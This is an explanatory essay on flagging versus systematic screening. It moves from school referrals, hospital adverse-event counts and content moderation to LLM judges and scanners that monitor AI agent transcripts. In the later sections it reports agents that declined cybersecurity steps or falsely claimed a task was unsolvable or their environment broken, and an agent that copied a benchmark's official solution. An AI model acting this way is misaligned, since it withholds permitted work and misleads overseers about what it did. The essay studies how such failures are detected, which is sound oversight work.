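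This affects errors in an unexpected way. A hypothetical teacher with a class of 25 ranks the pupils' reading perfectly and always refers the two weakest.

| Pupils who need help | Pupils who need help and are referred | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 100% |

With a fixed detector, sensitivity stays the same when problems become more common. With this teacher it collapses, and the school with the most struggling children misses the largest share of them. Every referral in that school is correct, so nobody who reviews the referrals will see anything wrong. (Real teachers don't follow a strict quota, but any tendency to judge by comparison pushes in this direction.)

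Teachers can also be both accurate and biased. *Special Education Referrals as an Index of Teacher Tolerance* reports both in teachers' referrals of 570 pupils for reading difficulties. The study tested the pupils' reading and compared their mix of sexes and ethnic groups with that of low-performing readers generally. Suppose, for example, that 90% of referred pupils read poorly, but boys make up 65% of referrals and only 50% of poor readers. Most referrals are then correct, but girls who read poorly are less likely to be referred than boys who do.

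Comparing teacher referral directly with screening requires both methods to cover the same children. In 2005, VanDerHeyden and Witt compared teacher referral with a screening model for all 182 first and second graders at one school, and broke down the errors by sex, ethnicity and whether the class was high- or low-achieving. Pupils who did poorly on at least one screening measure went on to a thorough assessment, which served as the reference standard. They were tested individually on the curriculum, given extra teaching and observed to see how they responded.

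In *Development and Validation of a Process for Screening Referrals to Special Education* (2003), VanDerHeyden, Witt and Naquin gave a thorough assessment to every pupil flagged by either the screen or a teacher, but not to pupils who passed every measure. This leaves the design open to verification bias, but assessing everyone flagged by either method limits the damage to a comparison of the two. Suppose the assessment confirms 30 of the pupils the screen flagged and 15 of those the teachers flagged. The screen's sensitivity is 30/N and the teachers' is 15/N, where N is the unknown number of pupils who need help. N cancels out of the ratio, so the screen is twice as sensitive however many pupils both methods missed.

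The doctoral thesis *Comparison of Four Screening Procedures for Identifying Students for Special Education* (Vanderheyden, 2001) had a very similar design and compared teacher referral with three other screening methods. A new screen called Problem Validation Screening was the most accurate of the four, both in classes where academic problems were common and in classes where they were rare. However, the new screen had an advantage because it resembled the reference standard. It combined short curriculum tests with a brief teaching session, while the reference standard combined longer curriculum tests with individual teaching. A child who has a bad day with that sort of test may do badly on both, and teachers, who were judging from months of ordinary lessons, would then appear to have missed a case. A reference standard that resembled none of the methods would have made the comparison fairer.

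In another study, teachers judged pupils under both methods. They filled in a structured questionnaire about every pupil, which identified 24 as at risk of emotional or behavioural problems. Only 11 of the 24 had already come to the school's attention through teacher referral. Hand, MacKenzie and colleagues (2025) cite this kind of evidence in *Extending the COSS Model to Youth Mental Health* to argue for screening over referral. Several of them work for the organisation that developed the screening programme they describe. The comparison is small and has no independent reference standard, so the other 13 pupils may include false alarms by the questionnaire. The teachers already had the information about those 13 pupils, and they reported it when asked about each child in turn.

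### Screening before referral in five schools

Problem Validation Screening later became part of a larger programme called STEEP, which five elementary schools adopted at different times. A staggered introduction gives weaker evidence than randomisation but stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. If the numbers change in each school soon after it adopts the programme, a district-wide trend is a less likely explanation.

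RTI Action Network's *Field Studies of RTI Effectiveness* summarises the results, which VanDerHeyden, Witt and Gilbertson published in 2007. Of the children whom schools evaluated for special education, a little over half qualified before STEEP and 69.5% afterwards. The reference standard is whether the child qualified for services.

The number of children found went down, unlike in Pennsylvania and Florida. Schools carried out fewer evaluations, and fewer children qualified. In STEEP, if a whole class is weak, the teacher works with the whole class. Children who still score at or below the 16th percentile see a school psychologist, and those who lack a skill get about ten minutes of individual help a day. The school considers evaluating a child for special education only after these steps.

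Some children who would once have entered special education may have needed only a few weeks of extra practice, which the programme gave them. The extra steps may also have delayed or discouraged evaluations for children who needed them. A rise in the share of evaluations that lead to services is consistent with both explanations. If 100 evaluations with 52 children qualifying became 50 evaluations with 35 qualifying, precision would rise from 52% to 70%, but 17 fewer children would qualify. Whether this was an improvement would depend on what happened to those 17, which could be learned only by following up the children who were never evaluated.

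The programme did seem to correct an overrepresentation of boys, who had made up 62% of the children evaluated, against an expected 50%. After STEEP, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But none of these changes can be attributed to screening alone, because schools introduced it together with the extra teaching and staff training. School psychologists trained one day a week for about 15 weeks, and teachers attended seven full days.

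### Harm recorded in hospital charts

The largest gap between flagging and screening comes from hospitals. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding adverse events, cases where medical care harmed a patient. The first was the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems, in which staff report incidents they notice. The second was a set of automated indicators from a US government agency. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, in which two or three hospital employees search a patient's chart for specific clues and read further when they find one.

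The study covered 795 patient records from three hospitals. American Medical News (2011) gives the counts by severity.

| Harm to the patient | Chart review | Automated indicators | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary, longer hospital stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needed life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
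| **Total** | **354** | **35** | **4** |

Chart review found about ten times as many events as the automated indicators did, and nearly 90 times as many as voluntary reports did. The "ten times" in the title refers to the first comparison.

Adverse events occurred in about a third of admissions, according to California Healthline's *Hospital Errors 10 Times Higher Than Previously Estimated, Study Finds*, so rarity can't explain why staff filed only four reports. Staff didn't reliably report the worst cases either, since none of the four reports concerned a death or a life-saving intervention. They may not have considered these events reportable. An adverse event needn't involve a mistake, and a nurse who sees a known side effect of a correctly prescribed drug may treat it without reporting it. If so, the staff and the chart reviewers were applying different standards, which explains part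 of the gap between their counts.

The automated indicators screened every record consistently but found only about a tenth of the events that people found in the same charts. They couldn't detect events that no rule covered. They did count four deaths, as many as chart review, so they may have been much more sensitive to deaths than to other events.

Sources disagree about what the total of 393 events represents. California Healthline says that the three methods together identified 393 events, which makes the shares 90%, 9% and 1%. But the methods' separate counts of 354, 35 and 4 add up to exactly 393, which would mean that no event was found by two methods. That is hard to believe, since two of them each counted four deaths. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes the 393 as the events that detailed expert chart review detected. If PSNet is right, 90% is the Global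 Trigger Tool's sensitivity against a stricter standard. If California Healthline is right, 90% is only the tool's share of the events found by at least one method, and events that all three missed aren't counted. The conclusion about voluntary reports holds either way, because even if the true total were 354, staff would have reported only about 1% of the events.

### What doctors do with a positive screen

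Screening can find a problem that nobody then acts on. Sheldrick, Breuer and colleagues (2016), in *A system dynamics model of clinical decision thresholds*, collected trials in which doctors' practices and clinics introduced screening for developmental and behavioural disorders. In the ten trials that reported referral rates for children who screened positive, doctors referred between 10% and 86% of them to a specialist. In some trials, referrals fell after screening began.

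Doctors relying on their own judgement miss many children with these disorders and wrongly flag others. Pooling earlier studies, Sheldrick and colleagues report that paediatric providers identified the disorders with 38.7% sensitivity and 87.7% specificity. At the 15% prevalence they use, a doctor who sees 1,000 children would find 58 of the 150 with a disorder and wrongly flag about 105 others.

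Signal detection theory suggests that this could result from poor information, although Sheldrick and colleagues attribute it to reluctance to refer. The two percentages imply a d′ of about 0.87, so doctors had difficulty telling the two groups of children apart. If a doctor with that ability considers a missed disorder three times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the best criterion at 15% prevalence gives a sensitivity of 38% and a specificity of 88%, almost exactly what the studies observed. Sheldrick and colleagues also consider a weight of three the most plausible. On these assumptions, doctors were setting a sensible criterion with poor information, but they were too strict if a miss is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

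Sheldrick and colleagues built a simulation to explain why better information doesn't always lead to more referrals. Their simulated doctor raises the threshold for referral after hearing about an unnecessary referral and lowers it after hearing about a missed disorder.

Doctors hear about unnecessary referrals more often than about misses. A specialist may write to say that a referred child is fine, but after a miss, the family may move away or another doctor may make the diagnosis years later. Suppose the doctor with 105 unnecessary referrals and 92 misses learns of 60% of the unnecessary referrals and 10% of the misses, which is 63 unnecessary referrals and 9 misses. Even if the doctor counts each miss three times, the unnecessary referrals weigh more than twice as much, and the doctor becomes stricter about whom to refer.

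A screening questionnaire gives the doctor a more accurate impression of each child but does not change the doctor's threshold for referral. In the simulation, doctors therefore still declined to refer many children with positive screens, and the number of referrals changed only modestly, as in many of the real trials. Giving doctors easier access to specialists and telling them about the children they had missed each lowered the threshold and improved detection. The researchers partly adjusted the model's settings to match the pooled accuracy figures, so these results are better treated as hypotheses than as evidence. But a similar pattern is likely wherever reviewers hear only about their false alarms.

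### Meta's switch to user reports

Most organisations in these studies moved from flagging towards screening. In January 2025, however, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decided to switch from automated detection to user reports for less severe violations of its rules. It kept automated detection for the most serious ones.

Before-and-after figures for a switch from software screening to user reports are easy to misread. Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts that break its rules, and its software removes 6,000 of them along with 4,000 harmless posts. After the switch, the platform removes 1,500 of the rule-breaking posts and 500 harmless ones.

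| | Software looks for violations | Users report violations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct removals | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Wrongful removals | 4,000 | 500 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 40% | 25% |
| Violating posts left up | 4,000 | 8,500 |

Wrongful removals fall by almost 90%, mostly because the platform removes far less content overall. The company could truthfully announce a huge reduction in wrongful removals while the number of violating posts left up more than doubled. Estimating how many violating posts remain requires reviewers to judge every item in a random sample of what people see on the platform, whether or not anyone reported it. A platform that stops using screening to enforce its rules therefore still needs it to measure how many violations it misses.

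Even with both numbers, Meta's change isn't a clean experiment. The company loosened some of its rules at the same time, so some posts stopped counting as violations. Users may also post differently once they know that software no longer scans their posts, and news events can change what people post from one quarter to the next. An appeal is itself a kind of flag, so any count of wrongful removals that depends on appeals misses cases where the user didn't appeal. A proper test would keep the rules fixed, randomly choose which communities or types of violation lose automated detection, and have reviewers judge random samples drawn the same way from both groups, without knowing which group is which.

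### From pupils and patients to AI outputs

The exact ratios in these studies shouldn't carry over to AI. A teacher watches a child for months, whereas a user may see one answer for ten seconds, so users could easily miss a larger share of problems than teachers do. The problems in these studies were also fairly common, affecting from a few percent of children to a third of hospital admissions. If 0.1% of a system's outputs are failures, a screen with the PHQ-9's sensitivity and specificity would raise about 250 false flags for every correct one.

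The reasons for the misses seem more likely to generalise. Florida's teachers noticed achievement rather than ability, and chatbot users may likewise notice clumsy writing more readily than a confidently stated falsehood. Unreported failures could therefore be as serious as reported ones. The hospital indicators are a warning against assuming that a scanner is thorough because it reads everything. AI reviewers may also judge by comparison, as teachers do, and pass a mediocre answer because the others in its batch are much worse.

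Screening AI transcripts should be easier than screening students in some respects. Students can be absent, refuse or drop out, and the Pennsylvania trial never reached 30% of those it meant to screen. A company that stores its transcripts can scan all of them, and scan them again when it has a better scanner. But there is still a shortage of people to confirm the flags, which made one school quit after a day.

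Flagging has one advantage with AI systems that it lacks in schools. Each child's depression is a separate case, and referring one child does nothing for the next. But an AI system can make the same mistake thousands of times, and a single report may be enough for an engineer to find the cause and fix every instance. If a mistake occurs n times and users independently report each instance with probability r, the chance of at least one report is

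1 − (1 − r)^n

If r is 0.5%, lower than even the hospital staff's rate, a mistake that occurs 2,000 times is almost certain to be reported at least once. One that occurs 20 times has about a 10% chance. User reports could therefore be a good way to discover a system's frequent, noticeable defects, even if they catch hardly any individual failures. Repetition barely helps when users can't recognise a mistake, because r is then close to zero.

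## Human review and automated screening of the same AI transcripts

Comparing people and software on the same transcripts should show which judges better, because neither has the advantage of wider coverage. But studies published in 2026 reach opposite conclusions. Software missed nearly everything that people found in one study, but caught mistakes that experts had overlooked in another.

Part of the disagreement comes from how each study decides which verdict is correct. If a study treats human review as the truth, software can at best match the reviewers. Reviewers may instead recheck their own verdicts, but if they do so only where the software's result differed, every mistake they find is one the software caught.

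### An ordering agent and its quality gate

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms. Instead of using real customers, the conversations came from a test program that picked a scenario, such as a dietary restriction or a cancellation, and ran it for five to nine customer messages in English or Mandarin.

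An analyst read the full conversations, including the agent's tool calls, and recorded a problem only after seeing it several times. In conversations 166 to 196, the analyst found nine recurring problems, and the automatic checks had caught two of them. The quality gate, an automatic pass-or-fail check, caught none of the 23 defects that human review confirmed in conversations 166 to 265.

The two results overlap and seem to contradict each other. If the gate passed all 100 conversations, it can't have caught two problems in the first 31. The system's ledger, which automatically records any conversation with a low quality score, probably caught those two. The paper calls the 23 problems "ledger defects", so the software may have recorded some of the defects that its gate let through.

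The quality scores come from an LLM judge, which reads each conversation and gives a pass or fail for each of three things: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone of voice and personalised its replies. The judge can also write a note about a suspected bug. The gate never reads the judge's scores or notes, and fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, doesn't reply or breaks a fixed rule.

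In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a suspected-bug note for 125.

| What the note described | Notes | Scored under brand voice | Failed by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order confirmation and other safeguards | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Contents of the cart | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tone of voice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Knowledge and tools | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **125** | **121** | **0** |

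A screening system can lose a failure because the judge doesn't see it, because the judge has nowhere to record it, or because nobody acts on the record. This system clearly had the second problem. The judge had no category for mistakes about confirmations or carts, so it scored 113 of those 114 notes under brand voice. Anyone who counted failures by category would have concluded that the agent's main problem was its tone. Across all the batches, the judge had no category for half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers found.

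Nothing that the judge wrote could affect the gate. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent hadn't replied. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent replied and the judge noted a quality problem. The gate therefore scored 0 out of 23 because of how the developers connected the parts, and the score is almost no evidence of whether language models can recognise these defects.

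It is less clear how reliably the judge detects defects. Zhang and colleagues argue that its notes often identify real ones, but they sorted the notes by keyword without checking whether each was right. Two annotators separately labelled 80 of the test conversations without seeing the judge's output, and at least one of them found a defect in 16, or 20%. The judge flagged a possible bug in 57% of the 220 conversations. If the two sets of conversations are similar, either about two thirds of its notes were false alarms or both annotators missed many defects. The paper suggests allowing these notes to be grounds for failing a conversation, but that might stop more than half of all conversations, including many without defects.

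The judge may also have blind spots. In one test, a customer asks for the price of a flat white, asks two questions about coffee, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. A judge has to look back three messages to know whether the agent confirmed the right order. The paper rates the chance of catching this kind of mistake as close to none. It gives a "medium" rating to mistakes visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language.

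The paper gives no counts to support these ratings, and it rates the detection of confirmation errors as very low even though 105 notes described that kind of problem. That rating may describe what the system reported rather than what the judge noticed.

The evidence comes from the development records of one product, and the test program was designed to favour difficult scenarios. Many of these involved mistakes that span several messages, which the automatic checks handle worst. The result for the 23 defects comes from a single analyst. The largest batch used a verifier "prompted to refute" each finding, which suggests that language models did some of what the paper calls human review.

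### Analytics agents and nine changed verdicts

Software did better in a study by researchers at Amazon. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined two agents that answer questions about supply-chain forecasts, partly by writing database queries. A domain expert for each agent labelled 36 recorded runs, judging five things separately, including whether the query was correct and whether the agent had used the right tools. By the final labels, 33 of the 72 runs had at least one failure.

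Three programs judged the same runs. One LLM judge read the full record, including the tool results. Another read the agent's answer and some added text. The third program used no language model and mostly compared text strings.

| | Failures caught, of 33 | False alarms, of 39 sound runs |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with the full record | 30 | 4 |
| LLM judge with text only | 29 | 19 |
| String comparison | 33 | 39 |

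The string comparison caught every failure by flagging every run. The two LLM judges had nearly the same sensitivity, but the text-only judge raised almost five times as many false alarms. It often couldn't check whether a claim matched the data because it had no access to the data.

Access to the full record also affected which failures the judges caught. In nine runs, the agent used the wrong tools or left out a necessary one. The judge with the full record caught eight of these, and the text-only judge caught one. When the researchers gave both judges the text of the database queries, each caught 25 of the 28 faulty queries. The text-only judge had missed failures because it lacked the evidence, unlike the ordering agent's judge, which had no suitable category.

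During the study, the experts changed nine labels from pass to fail after software had flagged the runs. In four of these cases, an agent had described a forecast as well calibrated when its own calculation showed a consistent bias. The reviewer didn't know how to interpret the calibration metric and had accepted the agent's explanation. The software judge had a rubric and detected that the explanation didn't match the numbers.

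The other five changes are less convincing. They concerned a filter that the agent had put in its database queries. The queries ran and returned correct results, but they broke a rule in the judge's rubric about how to write them, which the reviewer had missed at first and agreed with on a second look. It is also unclear how the queries broke the rule, because the paper's own example of a correct query for that agent uses the same filter.

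The paper doesn't report that anyone re-examined the runs that software had passed. This could cause verification bias, because any failure missed by both the expert and the software is still labelled a pass. The judge with the full record passed 35 runs whose final label was also pass. If five of those contained failures, its sensitivity would be 30 out of 38, or 79%, instead of 91%.

Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues recalculated the results without the nine changed cases, and sensitivity fell only to 88%. The corrections therefore weren't responsible for the high score, but this check can't detect failures that nobody noticed. The study also doesn't show that software could replace the experts, because even the best judge missed three failures that the experts had labelled.

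The judges were also inconsistent. When the researchers had each judge assess the same run five times, the judge with the full record gave the same pass-or-fail verdict all five times in 82% of cases on average, and the text-only judge did so in 92%. The researchers conclude that neither judge is reliable enough to approve or block software releases automatically, and they recommend using the judges to look for patterns across many runs instead.

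Software also found a serious bug by writing new test questions. For questions about a single product, one agent wrote a query its database didn't support. The database returned an empty result instead of an error, and the agent reported no data. Manual spot checks had missed this because the query looked valid. But none of the original 72 runs had triggered the bug, so the software found it through wider coverage, not better judgment of the same transcripts.

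### Scanning for flaws in benchmarks

A third study found large misses on the software side and also some flaws that people might have overlooked. The researchers behind *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, looked for faults in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which people test AI agents. A failure here is a fault in the test, not in the agent's work. They searched for four kinds:

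- The agent can get hold of the answer without doing the task.
- A tool breaks, so the agent fails for reasons unrelated to its ability.
- The agent can pass by guessing.
- The instructions don't specify the answer's format, so the benchmark may mark a correct answer wrong.

People and scanners graded transcripts from 0 to 3, and a grade of 2 or 3 counted as a flaw. The scanners were two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with identical instructions. On the test set, people gave 742 grades across the four kinds of flaw and may have graded some transcripts more than once.

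The researchers also combined the two scanners' grades in two ways. Under the "either" rule, one grade of 2 or 3 is enough to flag the transcript. The "average" rule takes the mean of the two grades and rounds it down. For example, grades of 3 and 0 average 1.5, which rounds down to 1, so the transcript isn't flagged.

Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, specificity and agreement with the human grades. An agreement score of 1 means identical grades, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

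| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Either | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available | 70%, 84%, 0.40 | 42%, 95%, 0.57 | 75%, 80%, 0.35 | 39%, 96%, 0.54 |
| Tool failure | 74%, 89%, 0.33 | 17%, 92%, 0.15 | 78%, 83%, 0.27 | 10%, 97%, 0.29 |
| Guessing | 93%, 86%, 0.75 | 44%, 94%, 0.65 | 93%, 83%, 0.70 | 52%, 96%, 0.76 |
| Unclear answer format | 25%, 97%, 0.74 | 45%, 89%, 0.49 | 61%, 87%, 0.52 | 15%, 98%, 0.67 |

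Sonnet 4.6 could barely recognise tool failures. It flagged 17% of the transcripts with a real tool failure and 8% of those without one. The estimate is rough because people confirmed only ten tool failures in the graded sample. GPT-5.4 didn't detect them well either, since only 16% of the tool failures it flagged were real.

The researchers suggest that tool failures were hard to identify because failed commands are common in agents' work, and identifying a real tool failure requires knowing what the benchmark's designers intended. The CORE-Bench benchmark deliberately leaves out software that the agent must install. GPT-5.4 often flagged the resulting errors as broken tools, while Sonnet 4.6 correctly treated them as part of the task. In another benchmark, a simulated customer told the agent which order contained a tablet. GPT-5.4 treated this ordinary part of the conversation as a leaked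 answer and gave it the worst grade.

Combining scanners helps most when they miss different cases. For unclear answer formats, GPT-5.4 missed 75% of the flaws and Sonnet 4.6 missed 55%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 41% of the flaws (0.75 × 0.55). Flagging a transcript when either scanner did would then catch 59%, and in practice it caught 61%. For guessing, adding Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.4 caught no additional cases and produced more false alarms.

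GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 unclear formats that people confirmed in the graded sample, or 70%, but its estimated sensitivity for this flaw is only 25%. The figures differ because the researchers deliberately graded a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones. When they reweighted the results to correct for this, as in the example of the cancer scan and biopsies, the six misses counted for much more.

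Graders could see the scanners' output on the test set, so the human grades weren't an independent reference standard. Graders rejected 81 of the 133 graded transcripts that GPT-5.4 had flagged for an available answer, so they didn't simply accept the flags. But they may have read less carefully when both scanners had found nothing, which would hide misses and make sensitivity look too high.

During development, people graded transcripts without seeing any scanner output. Compared with those grades, GPT-5.4 had 53% sensitivity for available answers and Sonnet 4.6 had 47%. On the test set, the figures were 70% and 42%. The two sets contained different benchmarks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of graders seeing the scanners' output.

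The paper reports that some of the confirmed flaws would have been difficult or impossible for its reviewers to find without help. In one transcript, an agent fixing a bug searched the project's history, found the official solution and copied it, including the explanatory comments. To notice this, a reviewer must connect a command at message 69 with code the agent wrote at message 86. The ordering study suggests that language models are bad at relating distant messages, but the scanner could read the whole transcript and knew what kind of flaw to look for.

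Scanners were more useful for finding flawed benchmarks than for identifying every flawed transcript. In every benchmark where people confirmed a type of flaw, the scanners had flagged that flaw at an elevated rate. A few flags can be enough to reveal the cause, as with user reports of a repeated mistake. The scanners also flagged many transcripts in some benchmarks where people found few or no flaws, so people still had to check the flags.

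### Refusals without the usual words

A more successful scanner began with people reading transcripts. Dubois and colleagues ran AI agents on cybersecurity challenges, and the agents scored lower than expected. The team read some of the low-scoring runs and found that agents were refusing to carry out key steps or giving up halfway. The researchers then tried their keyword search for words such as "sorry".

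The keyword search found a few refusals, but further reading showed it was inadequate. Models phrased their refusals in many ways, and the wording changed between generations. Some transcripts contained a clear refusal but none of the obvious words. The paper doesn't report how many refusals the search missed, so the search's sensitivity is unknown.

The researchers replaced it with an LLM judge that read whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at the start and then do the task anyway. On 400 labelled samples, the judge scored 0.998 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1. The benchmark scanners scored between 0.14 and 0.74 when used individually. Refusals are probably easier to judge than benchmark flaws because the evidence is in the transcript and seldom depends on what a test's designers intended.

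The figure needs some caution because a researcher on the project supplied the labels. Checking the results also showed that the definition of an indirect refusal missed some agents that avoided the work by claiming the task was unsolvable or their computing environment was broken. The researchers added this behavior to the definition and ran the judge again, but they don't report its accuracy after the change.

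In this case, people discovered the problem, and software could then look for it in every transcript. The keyword search failed because it detected words that often accompany refusals rather than the refusals themselves. An LLM judge with a narrow definition could fail in the same way, and someone would have to read transcripts it had passed to find out.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

Planting errors is one way to avoid depending on human labels. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, using scientific papers instead of transcripts. They inserted 357 errors, from a slightly altered number to a reversed conclusion, into 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers, then had twelve AI systems review them. The study shows how much automated reviewers differ from one another, but because no human reviewers took part, it can't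 show whether people would have found more errors.

No single detection rate describes software, because results vary widely with the model and its instructions. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found about 60% of the planted errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and look up papers, found 29% with the one-sentence instruction and 61% with detailed instructions.

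Claude Code never retrieved the cited papers, so having access to them didn't help. Skepthical, a system the researchers built themselves, always tried to retrieve and read cited papers. It found 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for the next best system. Its advantage disappeared in machine learning, perhaps because the language models had already learned that literature well.

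Zubeldia and colleagues also measured false positives by giving the systems clean copies of the papers, with no planted errors. Most systems had a "false-positive rate" below 10%, but this is the share of their flags that were clearly wrong. It can mislead because it can rise even when the number of false positives falls. On the clean machine-learning papers, 12 of GPT-5.5's 131 flags were false (9%) with the short instruction, compared with 9 of 69 (13%) with detailed instructions.

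The low rates have other causes too. The clean copies were real papers that could contain real errors, so a flag on one might be correct. The researchers also counted ambiguous flags separately from false ones.

Software made almost all of these decisions. Panels of language models judged some types of flag, and programs checked others, including the mathematics flags, which were checked by Skepthical's own mathematics module. The only human check covered one paper and examined whether systems had found the planted errors, not whether their other flags were false. The false-positive figures are therefore less certain than the detection rates, since the researchers knew which errors they had planted.

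### Which failures each method found best

Software did best when somebody had already described the mistake and the software could read the evidence for it, so a scanner's success may depend a lot on the people who wrote its rubric. One such mistake was the misread forecast metric, which looked plausible to a reviewer who lacked the right knowledge. Software is also well suited to finding copied solutions in long transcripts, because it can compare distant passages in every run.

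People were better at recognising problems that the software's designers hadn't anticipated. They noticed the refusals before anyone had written a refusal scanner, and they found recurring cart and confirmation problems for which the ordering agent's judge had no category. They also recognised when an apparent fault was an intended part of a test. Reviewers need to know the system well to do this, and even specialists can miss faults, as the experts who passed faulty forecasts did.

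Neither method is clearly better at catching mistakes that span several messages. The ordering agent's gate missed them all, but it would have missed any other mistake in reply quality, and a scanner that read whole transcripts did find copied answers. A fairer test would be to plant several kinds of error in transcripts and give people and software the same full records, with neither seeing the other's verdicts.

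## What users of deployed AI systems report and what they miss

Unlike the reviewers in those studies, users of a deployed AI system haven't agreed to look for failures, and each usually sees only their own conversations. Their reactions can appear in the conversation itself, if they correct the system or lose patience with it, and in the ratings and complaints they send to the company.

### Failures that drew no reaction

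In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof looked for such reactions in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to the chatbot in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof excluded immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit conversations, randomly sampled 100,000 of the remaining English conversations, and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, label them. The model marked 62,557 as containing a failure.

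| What the user did | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reacted ("visible") | 7,632 | 12% |
| Didn't react ("invisible") | 49,368 | 79% |
| Reacted to some failures but not others ("mixed") | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a company watching for overt signs such as complaints and corrections would catch only 12% of failures. By their figures, however, it would find something wrong in 21% of the failed conversations, because the mixed ones also contain an overt reaction.

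In the first stage of labelling, three language models read each conversation and tagged it with signals, 50 about the AI and 13 about the user, such as the AI making a factual error or the user expressing frustration. The annotator then read only a short summary of these tags and decided from it whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted.

To test this process, Potts and Sudhof compared the labels that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave to 10,000 conversations. They report 94% agreement when the models worked from the summaries and 86% when they worked from the conversations alone. These figures average the agreement on four yes-or-no questions, one for each possible label (visible, invisible, mixed or no failure). When the models give a conversation different labels, they still agree on two of the four questions. They therefore labelled about 12% of conversations differently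 with the summaries, not 6% as Potts and Sudhof write, and about 28% without them.

Higher agreement needn't mean more accurate labels, because two models that read the same summary will tend to reach the same verdict even if the summary is wrong. In the first stage, the models read the conversations themselves and agreed only moderately on whether the AI had made a factual error (a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.49). Potts and Sudhof read some conversations to develop their categories, but they don't report how often the final labels matched a person's judgement. In other studies, LLM judges have missed many failures and flagged many that weren't real, so the total of 62,557 is uncertain too.

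Even if the labels are right, a user who types "no, that's wrong" to a chatbot has reacted visibly but hasn't filed a report. The company learns of the reaction only if a person or a program reads the conversation.

A user who doesn't complain may still have noticed the failure. The annotator's instructions define an invisible failure as one that the user either "did not catch" or did not react to. In the most common pattern among the failures, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, the user stops replying although the problem remains unsolved. That user may know that the answer was useless. Users are more likely to miss the failure in two other common patterns, one where the AI confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it, and one where it gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask.

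In 63% of the conversations, the user also sent only one message, so the transcript couldn't show a reaction to the answer. Among failures in longer conversations, the invisible share falls to 50%. Potts and Sudhof's figures imply that single-message conversations account for most invisible failures, although they say otherwise. Only 13,189 failed conversations contain any reaction. If these make up half of the failures in longer conversations, at most another 13,189 longer conversations failed invisibly. The other 36,000 or so invisible failures, nearly three quarters of the total, must come from single-message conversations.

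The 50% figure is therefore more informative. Even users who kept talking to the chatbot gave no sign of a problem in half of the failed conversations. They were most likely to react in software development, where a user can run the code and see it break. This suggests that a subject may draw few complaints because users can't easily check the answers, rather than because the system does well.

Both researchers work for Bigspin AI, which gives them an interest in finding that ordinary monitoring misses a lot. The company's *llms.txt* (2026), a file that describes it to AI systems, advertises the detection of "conversation failures that standard monitoring misses". But the study's code and data are public, so others can check the labels.

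### Old questions answered by newer models

The WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now old. Potts and Sudhof therefore had four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, answer the messages from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the new ones, but the annotator still labelled the vast majority of the remaining failures invisible.

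The replay can't support that conclusion, because the people who had asked the questions never saw the new answers, so they couldn't react to them. "Invisible" can therefore mean only that the record contains no user reaction, which is true of every answer in the replay by design. Newer models may well make mistakes that are harder to notice, but finding out would require real users.

The replay is better evidence that newer models fail less often, although it may exaggerate the improvement. Potts and Sudhof argue that Opus 4.6 can reliably find failures in the old answers because it is much more capable than the models that wrote them. It lacks that advantage when it judges its own answers or those of GPT-5.4. If a model makes a false claim because it has learned something incorrect, it may also fail to mark the claim as wrong.

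The starting point of 41.7% is also puzzling. If about 36,000 of the 63,000 single-message conversations in the main sample failed, their failure rate was about 57%. The rate in a random sample of 2,000 would rarely differ from that by more than two or three percentage points, so the labels may depend on details of how the researchers ran the annotation.

Another version of the abstract for *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, probably an earlier one, estimated that 94% of such failures would persist even with a more capable model. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a replay in which the failure rate fell by more than three quarters, although the replay covered only single messages.

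### Ratings set beside users' notes

Logs don't show what users thought when they reported nothing. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues asked users directly. Over two weeks, students at a university in the northeastern United States used ChatGPT as they normally would and submitted conversations through a browser extension. They rated their satisfaction with each conversation from 1 to 5, and could also state its purpose and describe how it had gone. The researchers analysed 194 conversations from 25 students.

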